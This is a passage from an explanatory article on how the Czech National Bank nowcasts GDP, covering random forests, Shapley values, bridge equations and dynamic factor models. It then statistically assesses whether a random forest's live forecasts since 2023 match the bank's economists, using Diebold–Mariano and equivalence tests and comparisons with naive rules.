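For a fall of 30% in traffic, the estimate is now −7.25%, which is at least the right order of magnitude for a lockdown. But the line depends heavily on two observations. If the statistical office made a routine revision to growth in quarter 8, from −0.3% to −0.4%, the slope would halve and the estimate for the same fall in traffic would be about −3.9%. Larger end groups and a penalty on steep slopes reduce this sensitivity, but they also weaken the response to a real collapse.

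Another remedy is to start with a linear model of GDP growth and train the forest on its errors. The linear model can extrapolate when the indicators move outside their past range, and the forest corrects it where thresholds or interactions matter. The bank could also flag quarters when the indicators leave that range and switch to a different model. This is easy to do because the forecaster knows the indicators before making the estimate. In April 2020, for example, it was already clear that electricity use and traffic had fallen outside the range of the training data.

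A linear model is only better in such a quarter if the old relationship still holds far outside its usual range. Blaha and colleagues mention a study of Japan in which the LASSO, a linear regression that sets the weights of the less useful indicators to zero, beat random forests at forecasting core inflation during an unprecedented acceleration. The forests may have done worse because they could not predict inflation rates beyond those in their training data, although other differences between the methods may also have contributed.

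### The order of the quarters

The algorithm treats the eight quarters as unconnected examples, but each quarter follows from the one before. Shuffling the rows of the table would produce the same kind of forest. Recessions usually last more than one quarter, and an indicator's link with GDP can weaken over the years.

Neighbouring quarters are similar, so when a random draw leaves out the second quarter of a recession but keeps the first and third, the tree still learns most of what it would have learned from the missing quarter. The trees are therefore more alike than the random sampling suggests, which raises the correlation between them, ρ, and makes averaging less useful. It also makes the test on left-out quarters too easy, because the tree may have been trained on the quarter just after the missing one, which no forecaster would have had at the time.

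To deal with this, researchers can draw blocks of consecutive quarters, for example a year at a time, so that a recession tends to fall entirely inside or outside a sample. They can also test the model only on quarters that come after its training data. Kant and colleagues did the latter in their comparison, refitting each model for every nowcast on a growing sample. The CNB's live test has the same advantage.

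The forest can also use the past more directly if the table has extra columns for earlier values of the indicators or of GDP growth. A split can then distinguish a first weak month from a third. Changes over the years are harder to handle because a standard forest gives a quarter from 2006 as much weight as one from 2025, even if factories now take less of their electricity from the grid. Making recent quarters more likely to be selected would help, but it would also reduce the useful amount of data, and 120 quarters are already few.

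### Which indicators moved the estimate

A single tree with four end groups is easy to explain, but 1,000 trees are too many to read through. Both Kant and colleagues and the CNB's inflation researchers use Shapley values, which divide an estimate among the indicators behind it. The method comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings when its members earn more together than alone.

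The first tree's estimate for the ninth quarter was 0.9%, and its average prediction over the eight past quarters was 0.2%. The two indicators therefore have to account for the difference of 0.7 percentage points.

With neither indicator known, the estimate is 0.2%. The method first adds the figure for truck traffic, 1.5%. The tree still needs a figure for electricity use, so the method tries the figures from all eight past quarters in turn. Three are above 0.6% and lead to a prediction of 0.9%, and five are below and lead to 0.3%. The average prediction is 0.525%, so adding truck traffic first raises the estimate by 0.325 percentage points. Adding the true figure for electricity use then raises it by another 0.375 points, to 0.9%.

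An indicator's contribution depends on the order in which the indicators are added. If only electricity use is known, at 1.1%, the forest's estimates average 0.35% across the eight past figures for truck traffic. Electricity use therefore adds 0.15 percentage points, and truck traffic then adds 0.55. An indicator's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

| Order | Truck traffic adds | Electricity use adds | Total |
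|---|---|---|---|
| Truck traffic first | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.7 |
| Electricity use first | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value | 0.4375 | 0.2625 | 0.7 |

An analyst could therefore report that the estimate is 0.9% because truck traffic added about 0.44 percentage points to the average of 0.2% and electricity use added about 0.26. For a forest, the analyst does the same for every tree and averages the results. The calculation grows quickly as indicators are added, since ten indicators can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Software therefore usually tries a random sample of orders or uses shortcuts based on the structure of the trees.

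The contributions always add up to the estimate, which makes them convenient for a briefing, but they describe the model rather than the economy. Kant and colleagues caution that an indicator's importance in a model may have no structural economic meaning. A truck-traffic contribution of 0.44 points does not mean that another thousand trucks would raise GDP. The method also relies on combinations of indicator values that may never occur. In the example, it paired a healthy rise in truck traffic with the electricity figure from the worst quarter in the table.

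A random forest divides importance among related indicators. If the table contained truck traffic on both German and Czech motorways, some trees would use one and some the other, and each would look less important than truck traffic as a whole. This is probably common with forests. Kant and colleagues found that their forest drew on the different groups of indicators much more evenly than the dynamic factor model or the LASSO did. Policymakers who ask why the estimate fell may therefore get a long list of small contributions, which an economist has to group into a few themes before it is of much use.

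## How the bank's economists make their estimate

The economists in Michl's comparison work in the CNB's Monetary Department, where a near-term forecasting team estimates growth, wages and prices before the official figures come out. *CNB's Forecasting and Policy Analyses System* (Czech National Bank, 2024) describes the team's tools as of October 2024. The team takes a weighted average of eight models of GDP, estimates the parts of GDP separately and adjusts the results using the economists' own knowledge. One of the eight models is a random forest, so by then the economists could look at a machine-learning estimate before settling on their own.

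### Four rounds a year

The Czech National Bank makes a full forecast every quarter. For its winter 2026 forecast, it used data available by 23 January, with some exceptions, and published the results 13 days later, on 5 February. It kept the same interval in the other three rounds of the year.

In each round the team estimates two quarters, the one that has just ended and the current one. On 23 January it had most of the surveys and some of the industrial data for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the current quarter was only three weeks old. Economists sometimes call an estimate of a finished quarter a backcast, to distinguish it from an estimate of a quarter still under way.

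The team's work on wages, prices and output overlaps because higher wages raise household spending, which raises GDP. In each round, the team revises its estimates several times until all three sets are consistent. At the first of two preparatory meetings, it presents the near-term outlook to the Bank Board, which sets interest rates, and compares the previous outlook with the latest data. Board members ask questions and give feedback, but the published numbers remain the staff's forecast.

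### Bridge equations

A bridge equation is the simplest standard way to get from monthly data to quarterly GDP. The forecaster averages a monthly indicator over each quarter and estimates how GDP growth has moved with it in the past:

GDP growth = a + b × growth of the indicator's quarterly average + error

Here are four invented quarters, with industrial output as the indicator. Both columns show percentage changes on the previous quarter.

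| Quarter | Industrial output | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The line with the smallest sum of squared misses has a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. It misses each of the four quarters by 0.1 percentage points.

Suppose it is the end of June and the index of industrial output averaged 100 in the first quarter. April's figure is 100.8, but those for May and June are not out yet. The forecaster uses the index's past pattern to estimate 101.0 for May and 101.2 for June. The second-quarter average is then 101.0, a rise of 1%, and the equation gives GDP growth of 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.5%.

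In mid-July the May figure comes out at 99.5, much lower than the forecaster had assumed, and the projection for June falls to 99.7. The quarterly average is now 100.0, which means industrial output has not grown, and the estimate of GDP growth drops to 0.2%.

Industry is only part of the economy, so forecasters usually estimate a separate equation for each indicator and average the results. If an equation with retail sales gives 0.7% and one with business confidence gives 0.3%, the average of these two and the industry equation is 0.5% before the bad news from industry. The bad news lowers the average only to 0.4%, because the other two equations do not contain industrial output.

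In the CNB working paper *Short-Term Forecasting of Czech Quarterly GDP Using Monthly Indicators*, Arnoštová, Havrlant and colleagues (2010) built their bridge equations this way and also included earlier quarters of each indicator. The bank still uses bridge equations, among other tools, to estimate current Czech wages and current growth in Germany, Slovakia, France, Italy, Spain and Austria, which matters for Czech exports.

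The method wastes some information. In the example, the forecaster filled in May's industrial output from earlier industrial output alone. If truck traffic had collapsed in May, the projection would have been the same.

### Dynamic factor models

A dynamic factor model avoids this problem by treating all the indicators as partial measurements of one thing, the general pace of the economy. Nobody can observe that pace, which economists call the factor, so the model estimates it from two equations. For indicator i in month t,

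xᵢ(t) = λᵢ f(t) + eᵢ(t)

f(t) = a₁ f(t − 1) + a₂ f(t − 2) + u(t)

The first equation splits each indicator x into a part that follows the factor f and a remainder e specific to that indicator, such as the effect of a strike on industrial output. The loading λ measures how strongly the indicator moves with the factor. In the second equation, the factor depends on its values in the previous two months plus a new shock u, so the forecaster can project the factor into months without data.

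Marek Rusnák of the CNB tested this version in *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, using 27 monthly indicators and GDP itself. The indicators with the largest loadings were foreign, such as German business confidence and German exports. The nowcasts were clearly worse without the foreign data, but dropping the surveys of Czech firms and consumers made little difference.

GDP is quarterly, so the model has to connect it to a monthly factor. If y(t) is the growth of GDP in the last month of the quarter, growth on the previous quarter is approximately

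⅓ y(t) + ⅔ y(t − 1) + y(t − 2) + ⅔ y(t − 3) + ⅓ y(t − 4)

The months in the middle of this sum count most. If output falls by 1.5% in June and stays at the lower level, growth is 0.5 percentage points lower in the second quarter and 1 point lower in the third.

When a new figure comes out, the Kalman filter compares it with the figure that the model had predicted. Only the difference, which forecasters call the news, changes the estimate:

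change in the factor = weight × (published figure − predicted figure)

weight = λP / (λ²P + R)

P is the variance of the factor estimate before the release, so it is large when the forecaster has little data about the month. R is the variance of the indicator's own noise.

Suppose a model estimates the factor at 0.4 and calculates quarterly GDP growth as 0.5 + 0.25 × the factor, which gives 0.6%. (To keep the arithmetic short, one month's factor stands for the whole quarter.) Industrial output has a loading of 0.5, so its predicted value is 0.2, in units of its usual swings. With P = 1 and R = 0.75, the weight is 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5. The published figure is −0.6, which is 0.8 below the prediction. The estimate of the factor therefore falls by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, to zero, and the estimate of GDP growth falls to 0.5%.

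A noisier indicator would have had less effect. If R were 3.75, the weight would be 0.125, and the same bad surprise would lower the GDP estimate by 0.025 percentage points. The order of publication also matters, because P drops from 1 to 0.75 after the industrial release. A second indicator with the same loading and noise as that release therefore gets a weight of 0.4.

A bad figure can also raise the estimate if it is better than the model predicted. If the model had predicted −1.0 for industrial output, a published −0.6 would add 0.05 points to estimated GDP growth.

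Rusnák followed one such estimate through 2011. In April, the model still forecast healthy growth for the third quarter. At the end of May, during the euro area debt crisis, almost all the new data were worse than predicted, and the estimate fell sharply. Weak foreign figures in August and weak Czech figures in September lowered it to zero by the end of the quarter. The preliminary official estimate in November confirmed that the economy had stalled, and the next release showed a small decline.

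This breakdown helps economists explain to a board why the estimate has changed since last month. Part of the change can come from revisions to old data or from re-estimating the loadings, and Rusnák calculated these effects separately. In late 2012, re-estimation alone could move the nowcast a lot, probably because his data covered a short period that included a severe recession.

### Combining eight models

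The CNB's eight GDP models use about 30 data series. They are dynamic factor models, the Rushin index and five machine-learning methods: the random forest, ridge regression, the LASSO, the elastic net and a support vector machine. Ridge regression is a linear regression that pulls every indicator's weight towards zero, which keeps it stable when there are many indicators. The elastic net combines ridge regression with the LASSO. A support vector machine fits a line or curve to past growth and ignores errors smaller than a chosen size.

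The bank gives more weight to models that have been more accurate. A common formula makes each weight proportional to 1 divided by the squared RMSE. A model with an RMSE of 0.3 points then gets four times the weight of one with 0.6. If the better model estimates growth of 0.6% and the worse one 0.1%, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5%, while a simple average would be 0.35%.

Unequal weights make sense because weak models can make a simple average less accurate. Arnoštová and colleagues averaged five models' forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth for 2005 to 2009, and the average had an RMSE of 0.97 percentage points. Three of the models did better alone, with RMSEs of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.89, but the average gave equal weight to the other two, which had RMSEs of 1.15 and 1.23.

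Past accuracy is also an imperfect guide, because after three years a forecaster has only 12 quarterly errors per model, and one lucky or unlucky quarter can change the weights considerably.

The Czech National Bank reports that in out-of-sample tests its combination cut the errors of the GDP nowcast by almost 20% in the turbulent period after 2021. That is a large improvement for a change of method, though it comes from a backtest. Part of the economists' accuracy in Michl's comparison may therefore come from machine learning, and their average error doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

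### Adding up the parts of GDP

The economists also estimate what households, firms, the government and foreign customers each bought. They derive household consumption mainly from wages and government measures, and exports from foreign demand and the exchange rate. Imports depend on exports and spending at home. No early indicator reliably tracks changes in inventories (the goods that firms add to or take out of their warehouses), so the economists rely mostly on judgement.

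This makes it easier to see where an estimate went wrong. When growth in the last quarter of 2025 was slightly above the forecast, the Czech National Bank could report that all the main components except inventories had done a little better than expected.

The components of GDP are much harder to estimate than the total. Rusnák's figures imply that the bank's nowcasts from 2009 to 2012 had an RMSE of about 3.9 percentage points for growth in exports and 4.7 for imports, but only 0.56 for GDP. Exports and imports together came to 146% of GDP in 2011. If exports were half of that, a 3.9-point error in their growth would alone shift the estimate of GDP growth by almost 3 points.

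Most of these errors must have cancelled out. Czech factories import many of the parts for the goods they export, so an economist who overestimates exports usually overestimates imports too. GDP includes only the difference between exports and imports, so an estimate of GDP can be good even when the economist is badly wrong about why GDP is changing.

### What judgement adds

Economists can use information that is not in any data series. Suppose a car plant producing 1.5% of GDP closes for two of a quarter's 13 weeks because of a strike. Output for the quarter falls by about 1.5% × 2/13 = 0.23%, roughly the average error in Michl's comparison. An economist who reads about the strike can subtract this from the estimate weeks before the industrial statistics come out. The economist can then add it back in the next quarter, when the plant reopens, whereas a model that projects the weakness forward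 would move the estimate the wrong way.

Tax changes can cause a similar problem. If a duty on cigarettes rises on 1 January, shops may stock up in December, and a model would treat the jump in sales as a sign of a strong economy. Sometimes the data are faulty. When the statistical office warns that a large exporter has reported late, an economist can ignore a sudden fall in exports.

According to the CNB's documentation, its economists limit the effect of one-off wage payments and swings in inventories, for example, so that a temporary change does not spread through the rest of the forecast. They also allow for events they know are coming, such as a rise in the minimum wage or a large investment that a company has announced.

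The Czech National Bank calls judgement "irreplaceable" and cites a test covering 2010 to 2019. One quarter ahead, the RMSE of its actual forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth was 41% lower than that of its medium-term model run without judgement. Four quarters ahead, it was 28% lower. But "judgement" in this test includes the near-term team's estimates, which come partly from other statistical models. The 41% is therefore the gain from everything the bank added to one model that it did not design for nowcasting. To isolate the economists' own contribution, the bank would have to compare the accuracy of the eight models' average before and after the economists adjusted it.

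The advantage of judgement probably fades quickly at longer horizons. Between 2005 and 2012, the bank's forecasts were better than the dynamic factor model's at two quarters ahead but slightly worse at five and six. Rusnák relates this to the economist Christopher Sims's argument that human forecasters do well because they can draw on many different sources at once, which helps mainly with the current quarter and the next.

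Judgement can also make an estimate worse. An economist may subtract 0.23 points for the strike when the models' estimates are already lower because the strike reduced electricity consumption. Economists can also be tempted to explain away bad news, because almost every weak figure has some special cause. Someone who discounts every weak figure will notice a recession late.

A preference for plausible-looking numbers has the same effect. In the years that Arnoštová and colleagues studied, the bank's staff used judgement partly to give GDP a "sensible and sufficiently smooth trajectory". This works well most of the time because growth usually changes gradually, but it works badly at the start of a recession, when growth can fall suddenly. If growth was 0.5% last quarter and the models now point to −0.6%, an economist who settles on −0.1% because it looks more reasonable discards much of the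 evidence of a downturn when that evidence is most useful.

### Earlier contests between models and economists

Czech researchers have compared models' forecasts with those of the CNB's economists since at least 2010. Arnoštová and colleagues tested their models on the years 2005 to 2009. The table shows the results for quarter-on-quarter GDP growth, forecast one quarter beyond the latest published figure. Because GDP figures were published late, the forecast quarter was usually the current one or one that had just ended.

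| Method | RMSE (percentage points) | RMSE relative to a naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CNB staff | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Principal components | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Bridge equations | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Naive forecast (average of the last four quarters) | 1.19 | 1.00 |

Arnoštová and colleagues ranked the staff's forecasts first, although three of the models had smaller errors. The staff had used the data available at the time, while the models used data that had since been revised, so the paper compares each with a naive forecast made from the same kind of data. The staff's error was 0.67 times that of the naive forecast, compared with 0.69 times for the best model.

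This lead is very narrow, and the staff and the models were tested over different periods. Records of the staff's forecasts began in the third quarter of 2006, so their test covered 14 quarters, while the models' covered 20. The financial crisis therefore made up a larger share of the staff's test. Naive forecasts do especially badly in a crisis, so the shorter period probably improved the staff's ratio. At two quarters ahead, forecasts from principal components were clearly better than the staff's, with a ratio of 0.68 against 0.80.

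Rusnák made a fairer comparison in 2013 by giving his model the data as they stood at the time. These are the RMSEs for estimates made at the end of each quarter, from the first quarter of 2005 to the third quarter of 2012, again for growth on the previous quarter.

| Method | Against the first official release | Against the figures of December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| CNB staff | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.49 | 0.73 |
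| Average of the two | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Bridge equations | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Naive forecast (same growth as last time) | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The gap between the staff and the dynamic factor model was not statistically significant. Rusnák notes that such tests typically need more than 100 observations, or over 25 years of quarterly estimates, to tell two forecasters apart.

The average of the AI and staff forecasts was more accurate than either one when measured against the first GDP release, but only as accurate as the staff forecast when measured against the later figures. The RMSEs imply that the correlation between the two forecasts' errors was about 0.6 against the first release and almost 0.9 against the later figures. The correlation was probably higher against the later figures because of revisions. When the statistical office changes a growth rate years later, both forecasts' errors shift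 by the same amount, and averaging can't remove that shift. In about 17 of their 32 comments on GDP releases in those years, the bank's economists attributed part of the deviation from their forecast to revisions.

*Forecasting Czech GDP Using Mixed Frequency Data Models*, which covered 2005 to 2014, also found the bank's forecasts more accurate at short horizons. In 2021, Gawthorpe introduced a random forest to the comparison. It was more accurate than the CNB and the finance ministry one step ahead, but only about as accurate over four quarters. Surveys of household and business confidence had a large influence on her model, although Rusnák's factor model had done just as well without them.

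Two years later, *Prediction of Czech GDP using mixed-frequency machine learning models* (Kotlan, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, got the opposite result. Kotlan tested ridge regression and a random forest at the end of each quarter and again 40 days later. Neither beat the official estimates, though ridge regression did better than the random forest.

Some of the disagreement comes from which estimates the models are compared with. Kotlan also compared his models with the Czech Statistical Office's estimates, which are based on reports from firms and which a model has little chance of beating. Timing can also decide the result. If a researcher gives the model all the data up to the end of a quarter and compares it with a forecast that the bank finished weeks earlier, the model may be more accurate only because it had newer data.

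The test period matters at least as much. Another Charles University thesis, *Předpověď růstu realného HDP evropských ekonomik na základě strojového učení*, on machine-learning forecasts of growth in European economies, found that machine learning was more accurate than dynamic factor models in stable periods and less accurate in volatile ones. Random forests did best in small economies such as Slovenia and Portugal during stable periods. Gawthorpe submitted her paper in March 2020, before any GDP figures for the pandemic were available, although she revised it later that year. A test that included the lockdowns would have been much harder for a random forest.

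In all these contests, the models' forecasts were backtests. Even Rusnák, who took great care over data vintages, knew how the 2009 recession had turned out when he built his model. Michl's live test, running since 2023, is newer evidence, and both the economy and the tools have changed a good deal since the contests of 2005 to 2014.

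## The comparison between model and economists since 2023

The CNB compares the random forest's unadjusted estimate with that of its economists, who can use all the bank's models and their own judgement. Both estimates are based on the same data and made on the same forecasting day.

The shared deadline matters because a few weeks of extra data can change which method is most accurate. In Kant and colleagues' Dutch data, a random forest was the most accurate method on average while a quarter was still under way, but a dynamic factor model did better once the quarter was over.

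### Details of the results

EconoTimes reports the two average errors and refers readers to the bank's blog for details. Its own account leaves several important questions open.

| Question | Answer in EconoTimes's account |
|---|---|
| Average errors | 0.22 points for the forest, 0.21 for the economists |
| Period | Since 2023, number of quarters not given |
| Quarterly or annual growth | Not given |
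| Error measure | "Average error", with no formula |
| GDP release used for scoring | Not given |
| Results of other machine-learning models | Not given |
| Bias (a tendency to be too high or too low) | Not given |
| Largest misses | Not given |
| Error of a naive rule | Not given |

The comparison must cover only a small number of quarters. The first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was due about two weeks before the Kyoto lecture. If the comparison includes that quarter, it covers 15 quarters if it began with the first quarter of 2023, or 12 if it began with the last. A Czech version of the blog post, the Czech National Bank's *Vyhodnocení přesnosti AI modelů nowcastingu HDP*, was online by July 2026. The second-quarter GDP figure came out on the last day of that month, so the Czech version probably covered 13 quarters at most.

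"Average error" most likely means the mean absolute error. If it meant the RMSE instead, the forest's mean absolute error would be about 0.18 points, assuming its errors are normally distributed. The errors are almost the same size whether they concern quarterly or annual growth.

Which quarter the estimates cover matters more, because the economists estimate two quarters in each round. An average error of 0.21 points would be impressive for a quarter only three weeks old, but less so for one that has already ended.

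If the forest's estimates were always 0.22 points too high, the bank could correct them by subtracting 0.22. It can't do that if the errors go in both directions. If the errors for the 13 quarters average 0.22 points in size and follow a bell curve, the largest would typically be about 0.5 points, nearly as much as the economy grows in a normal quarter.

### What a gap of 0.01 points can show

Over 13 quarters, the forest's average error of 0.22 percentage points adds up to 2.86 points, and the economists' average of 0.21 adds up to 2.73. If the forest's error in a single quarter had been 0.13 points smaller, the two averages would have been equal, and if it had been 0.26 points smaller, the forest would have led by 0.01. The averages are also rounded, so the actual gap could be anything from just above zero to just under 0.02.

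Economists usually test such gaps with a method that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each quarter, the analyst subtracts the economists' absolute error from the machine's:

d = |machine's miss| − |economists' miss|

If both are equally good, d averages zero in the long run. The Diebold–Mariano statistic divides the observed average of d by the amount that this average would typically vary through luck. With n quarters and a variance v of the differences, it is

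DM = average of d / √(v/n)

Here is an invented example with five quarters, which produces the same two averages as the CNB's comparison.

| Quarter | Machine's miss | Economists' miss | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.21 | +0.01 |

The variance of d is 0.0124, so DM = 0.01 / √(0.0124/5) = 0.20. In a long series, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that luck alone would produce a value that extreme only one time in 20.

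In short series, the original test finds differences too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

where h is the number of quarters between the latest official figure and the quarter to be estimated. They also replaced the limit of 1.96 with a stricter one that depends on n. For h = 1 and five quarters, the factor is √(4/5) = 0.89, so the statistic falls to 0.18 and the limit rises to 2.78.

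On 23 January 2026, the latest official figure was for the third quarter of 2025, so h was 1 for the fourth quarter and 2 for the first quarter of 2026. When h is 2, one surprise can affect two consecutive forecast errors, so the variance has to include the covariance between errors in neighbouring quarters. The correction is also stronger. With 13 quarters, the factor is 0.96 for h = 1 and 0.88 for h = 2.

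Applying the test to the CNB's numbers requires assuming how much d varies from quarter to quarter. Suppose there are 13 quarters, h is 1 and the standard deviation of d is 0.10 points. The standard error of the average is then 0.10/√13 = 0.028, and the corrected statistic is 0.01/0.028 = 0.36, far below the limit of 2.18. If the model and the economists were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 72% of the time.

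The 95% interval for the true gap runs from −0.05 to +0.07 points. The model's average error could therefore be about a quarter smaller than the economists' or about a third larger. The width of the interval depends on the assumed standard deviation.

| Assumed standard deviation of d | Standard error with 13 quarters | 95% interval for the true gap | Quarters needed to detect a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
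| 0.05 | 0.014 | −0.02 to +0.04 | 196 |
| 0.10 | 0.028 | −0.05 to +0.07 | 784 |
| 0.20 | 0.055 | −0.11 to +0.13 | 3,136 |

The last column shows how long a series has to be for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01. It comes from a standard approximation:

quarters = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the bank would need 784 quarters, or 196 years.

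A standard deviation of 0.10 is probably somewhat optimistic. If the forest's and the economists' errors follow a bell curve and average about 0.215 points in size, the standard deviation is 0.11 when the correlation between the errors is 0.9, and 0.19 when it is 0.6. When Rusnák compared the bank's staff with his dynamic factor model, the correlation was about 0.6 for errors measured against the first GDP release. It may be higher here because the economists can use the forest's estimate.

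### Testing for equality

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a test on a short series often misses real differences. If the model's true average error were 0.05 points larger than the economists', a Diebold–Mariano test on 13 quarters would miss the difference more than half the time, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.10. By stopping the comparison early enough, a bank could find no significant difference between its economists and almost any reasonable model.

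To show that the model forecasts "as well as" the economists, the bank would need an equivalence test. The bank would first choose a margin, the largest gap in accuracy that would make no practical difference. It would then test two claims, that the model is worse by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin. If the bank can reject both at the 5% level, it can treat the model and the economists as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

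With 13 quarters and a standard deviation of 0.10, the 90% interval runs from −0.039 to +0.059.

| Margin (percentage points) | Does the whole interval fit? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | Equivalence not shown |
| 0.05 | No, +0.059 is too high | Equivalence not shown |
| 0.10 | Yes | Equivalent within 0.10 |

The result depends heavily on the margin, so the bank should choose it before looking at the data. A margin of 0.10, the smallest step in the published growth figures, is almost half the economists' average error, so a model with an average error of 0.30 would count as equally good. A margin of 0.05 is more reasonable. If the model and the economists were equally accurate, the bank would need about 34 quarters, or eight and a half years, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.05.

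The bank may only care whether the model is worse than the economists, since nobody would object if it were better. It would then need only the first of the two tests, but that test still fails because the upper end of the interval exceeds 0.05.

Equal accuracy is therefore a good guess. A gap of 0.1 points or more in either direction looks unlikely if the assumed standard deviation is roughly right, but a gap of 0.05 is quite possible.

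### Comparison with a naive rule

The model and the economists could also have been equally accurate because growth was easy to predict. To rule this out, forecasters compare forecast errors with those of naive rules that use no indicators, such as assuming that growth will match the previous quarter's or the average of the last four quarters.

The published figures allow a rough calculation for five recent quarters. Annual growth was 2.4% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.6% in the second, according to UniCredit (2025). In the next four quarters it was 2.8%, 2.6%, 2.2% and 2.0%. In the last three of those quarters, GDP grew by 0.6%, 0.2% and 0.4% from the previous quarter.

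Annual growth is roughly the sum of four quarterly growth rates, so growth in the third quarter of 2025 must have been about 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8%. The same method gives about 0.6% for each of the first two quarters of 2025. The last two columns show how far off each rule would have been.

| Quarter | Growth on the year (%) | Growth on the quarter (%) | Miss of "same as last quarter" | Miss of "average of last four" |
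|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second | 2.6 | about 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2025, third | 2.8 | about 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 2025, fourth | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2026, first | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 2026, second | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Average error | | | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Both rules, which require only simple arithmetic, did slightly better over these five quarters than the forest and the economists did over the whole comparison.

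The CNB's estimates may still be useful. The comparison also covers 2023 and 2024, when the rules may have done much worse. Some of the growth rates in the table include revisions that nobody had at the time, and rounding could change a single miss by 0.1 points or more. The rules also need the previous quarter's official figure. With only the figure from two quarters earlier, an estimator using either rule would have had an average error of 0.25 over the last four quarters in the table.

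But the calculation does show that an average error of 0.22 is not by itself evidence of skill. A common way to express skill is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error / naive rule's average error)

The forest's skill would be 12% if a naive rule had an average error of 0.25 over the whole period, and 45% if the rule's error were 0.40. The bank has the data to calculate the actual skill, which would be more informative about the forest than the comparison with the economists is.

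Naive rules do worst when growth changes suddenly, which is when a central bank most needs a good estimate. In the first quarter of 2026, growth fell to 0.2% and both rules missed by at least 0.4 points. UniCredit Bank had predicted 0.2% in March, partly because the government had to work with a provisional budget until the second half of that month, which may have reduced construction and government consumption. UniCredit noted that none of the indicators it had discussed covered government consumption, so this part of the prediction came from following the news. This is only one quarter, but it supports the usual argument for economists' judgement.

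### Economists who can see the machine's estimate

The forest is one of the economists' eight GDP models, so their estimates are not independent of its forecasts. If the economists gave the forest a weight of one eighth and made no further changes, an eighth of each of its errors would carry over into their estimate. If they copied the forest, they would tie with it every time, and the comparison would not measure their skill.

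In one respect this makes the forest's result more impressive. The economists had all the information the forest used, as well as seven other models, knowledge of current events and the forest's own estimate. If the extra information was useful and they used it well, they should have been clearly more accurate. They were more accurate by only 0.01 points, which could easily be luck.

The economists could measure how much the forest helps them by writing down one estimate before they see its output and another afterwards, then comparing the accuracy of the two. The first estimate would also allow a fairer comparison between the economists and the forest.

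The forest isn't fully independent of people either. Somebody at the bank chose the indicators, decided how to adjust them for the seasons and set the rules for growing the trees. The phrase "without human intervention" can apply only to the step from the data to the estimate.

The choice of model could also make the forest look better than it is. The Czech National Bank's English blog post, *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?*, uses the plural "models" in its title, and the bank's toolkit contains five machine-learning methods. If five equally good models ran side by side for 13 quarters, with a correlation of 0.9 between their misses, the most accurate would look about 0.025 points better than it is through luck alone. That is more than twice the gap between the forest and the economists.

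EconoTimes doesn't say whether the bank chose the forest for the comparison in 2023 or in 2026, after seeing which model had done best. If it chose in 2026, the forest's true average error is probably somewhat higher than 0.22. Publishing the errors of all five models would let readers judge for themselves.

### A period without a deep recession

The test period was easy to forecast. After the large misses of 2020 to 2022, the Czech National Bank's forecast errors returned to their usual size in 2023 and shrank further in 2024. They were small even compared with the calm years from 2016 to 2018, according to the bank's *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts*.

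The war in Iran raised oil prices in 2026, but the Czech economy did not fall into a deep recession. The Czech National Bank lowered its growth forecast for the year from 2.9% in February to 2.2% in August. Komerční banka (2026), a large Czech commercial bank, judged in July that the oil shock had affected the economy without fundamentally changing its growth prospects, and still expected growth of 2.1% for the year.

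A single bad quarter could change the comparison. Suppose both sides keep their present average errors for 12 quarters and then output collapses. The forest can't estimate a fall deeper than any in its training data, so it might miss by 1.5 points while the economists miss by 0.8. Over all 13 quarters, the forest's average error would be 0.32 points and the economists' 0.26, a gap six times as large as it is now.

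The economists might instead do worse in a recession, because a preference for smooth forecasts could make them slow to recognise it, while a forest model trained on the pandemic quarters can estimate very large falls. The results since 2023 are not enough to settle this, and a backtest on 2008 and 2020 would be biased by hindsight.

### The value of a live test

The comparison took place in real time, which is its great strength, because hindsight can make a model look more accurate in a backtest than it is. Hindsight is an even bigger problem with language models. In an earlier trial of inflation forecasting, the Czech National Bank told a language model to pretend it was at a past date, although the model's training text might well have included what happened next.

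A live test also includes everyday problems such as late data and broken data feeds. A model that does well despite them is more likely to be useful than one that has only done well on a researcher's cleaned data set.

The result is useful to the bank even if the forest never becomes more accurate. This one automatic model was almost as accurate as a team with eight models and detailed knowledge of the economy. It can produce a new estimate whenever data arrive, for example every Monday, while the team completes four rounds a year. Economists could spend less time on routine estimates and more on unusual quarters.

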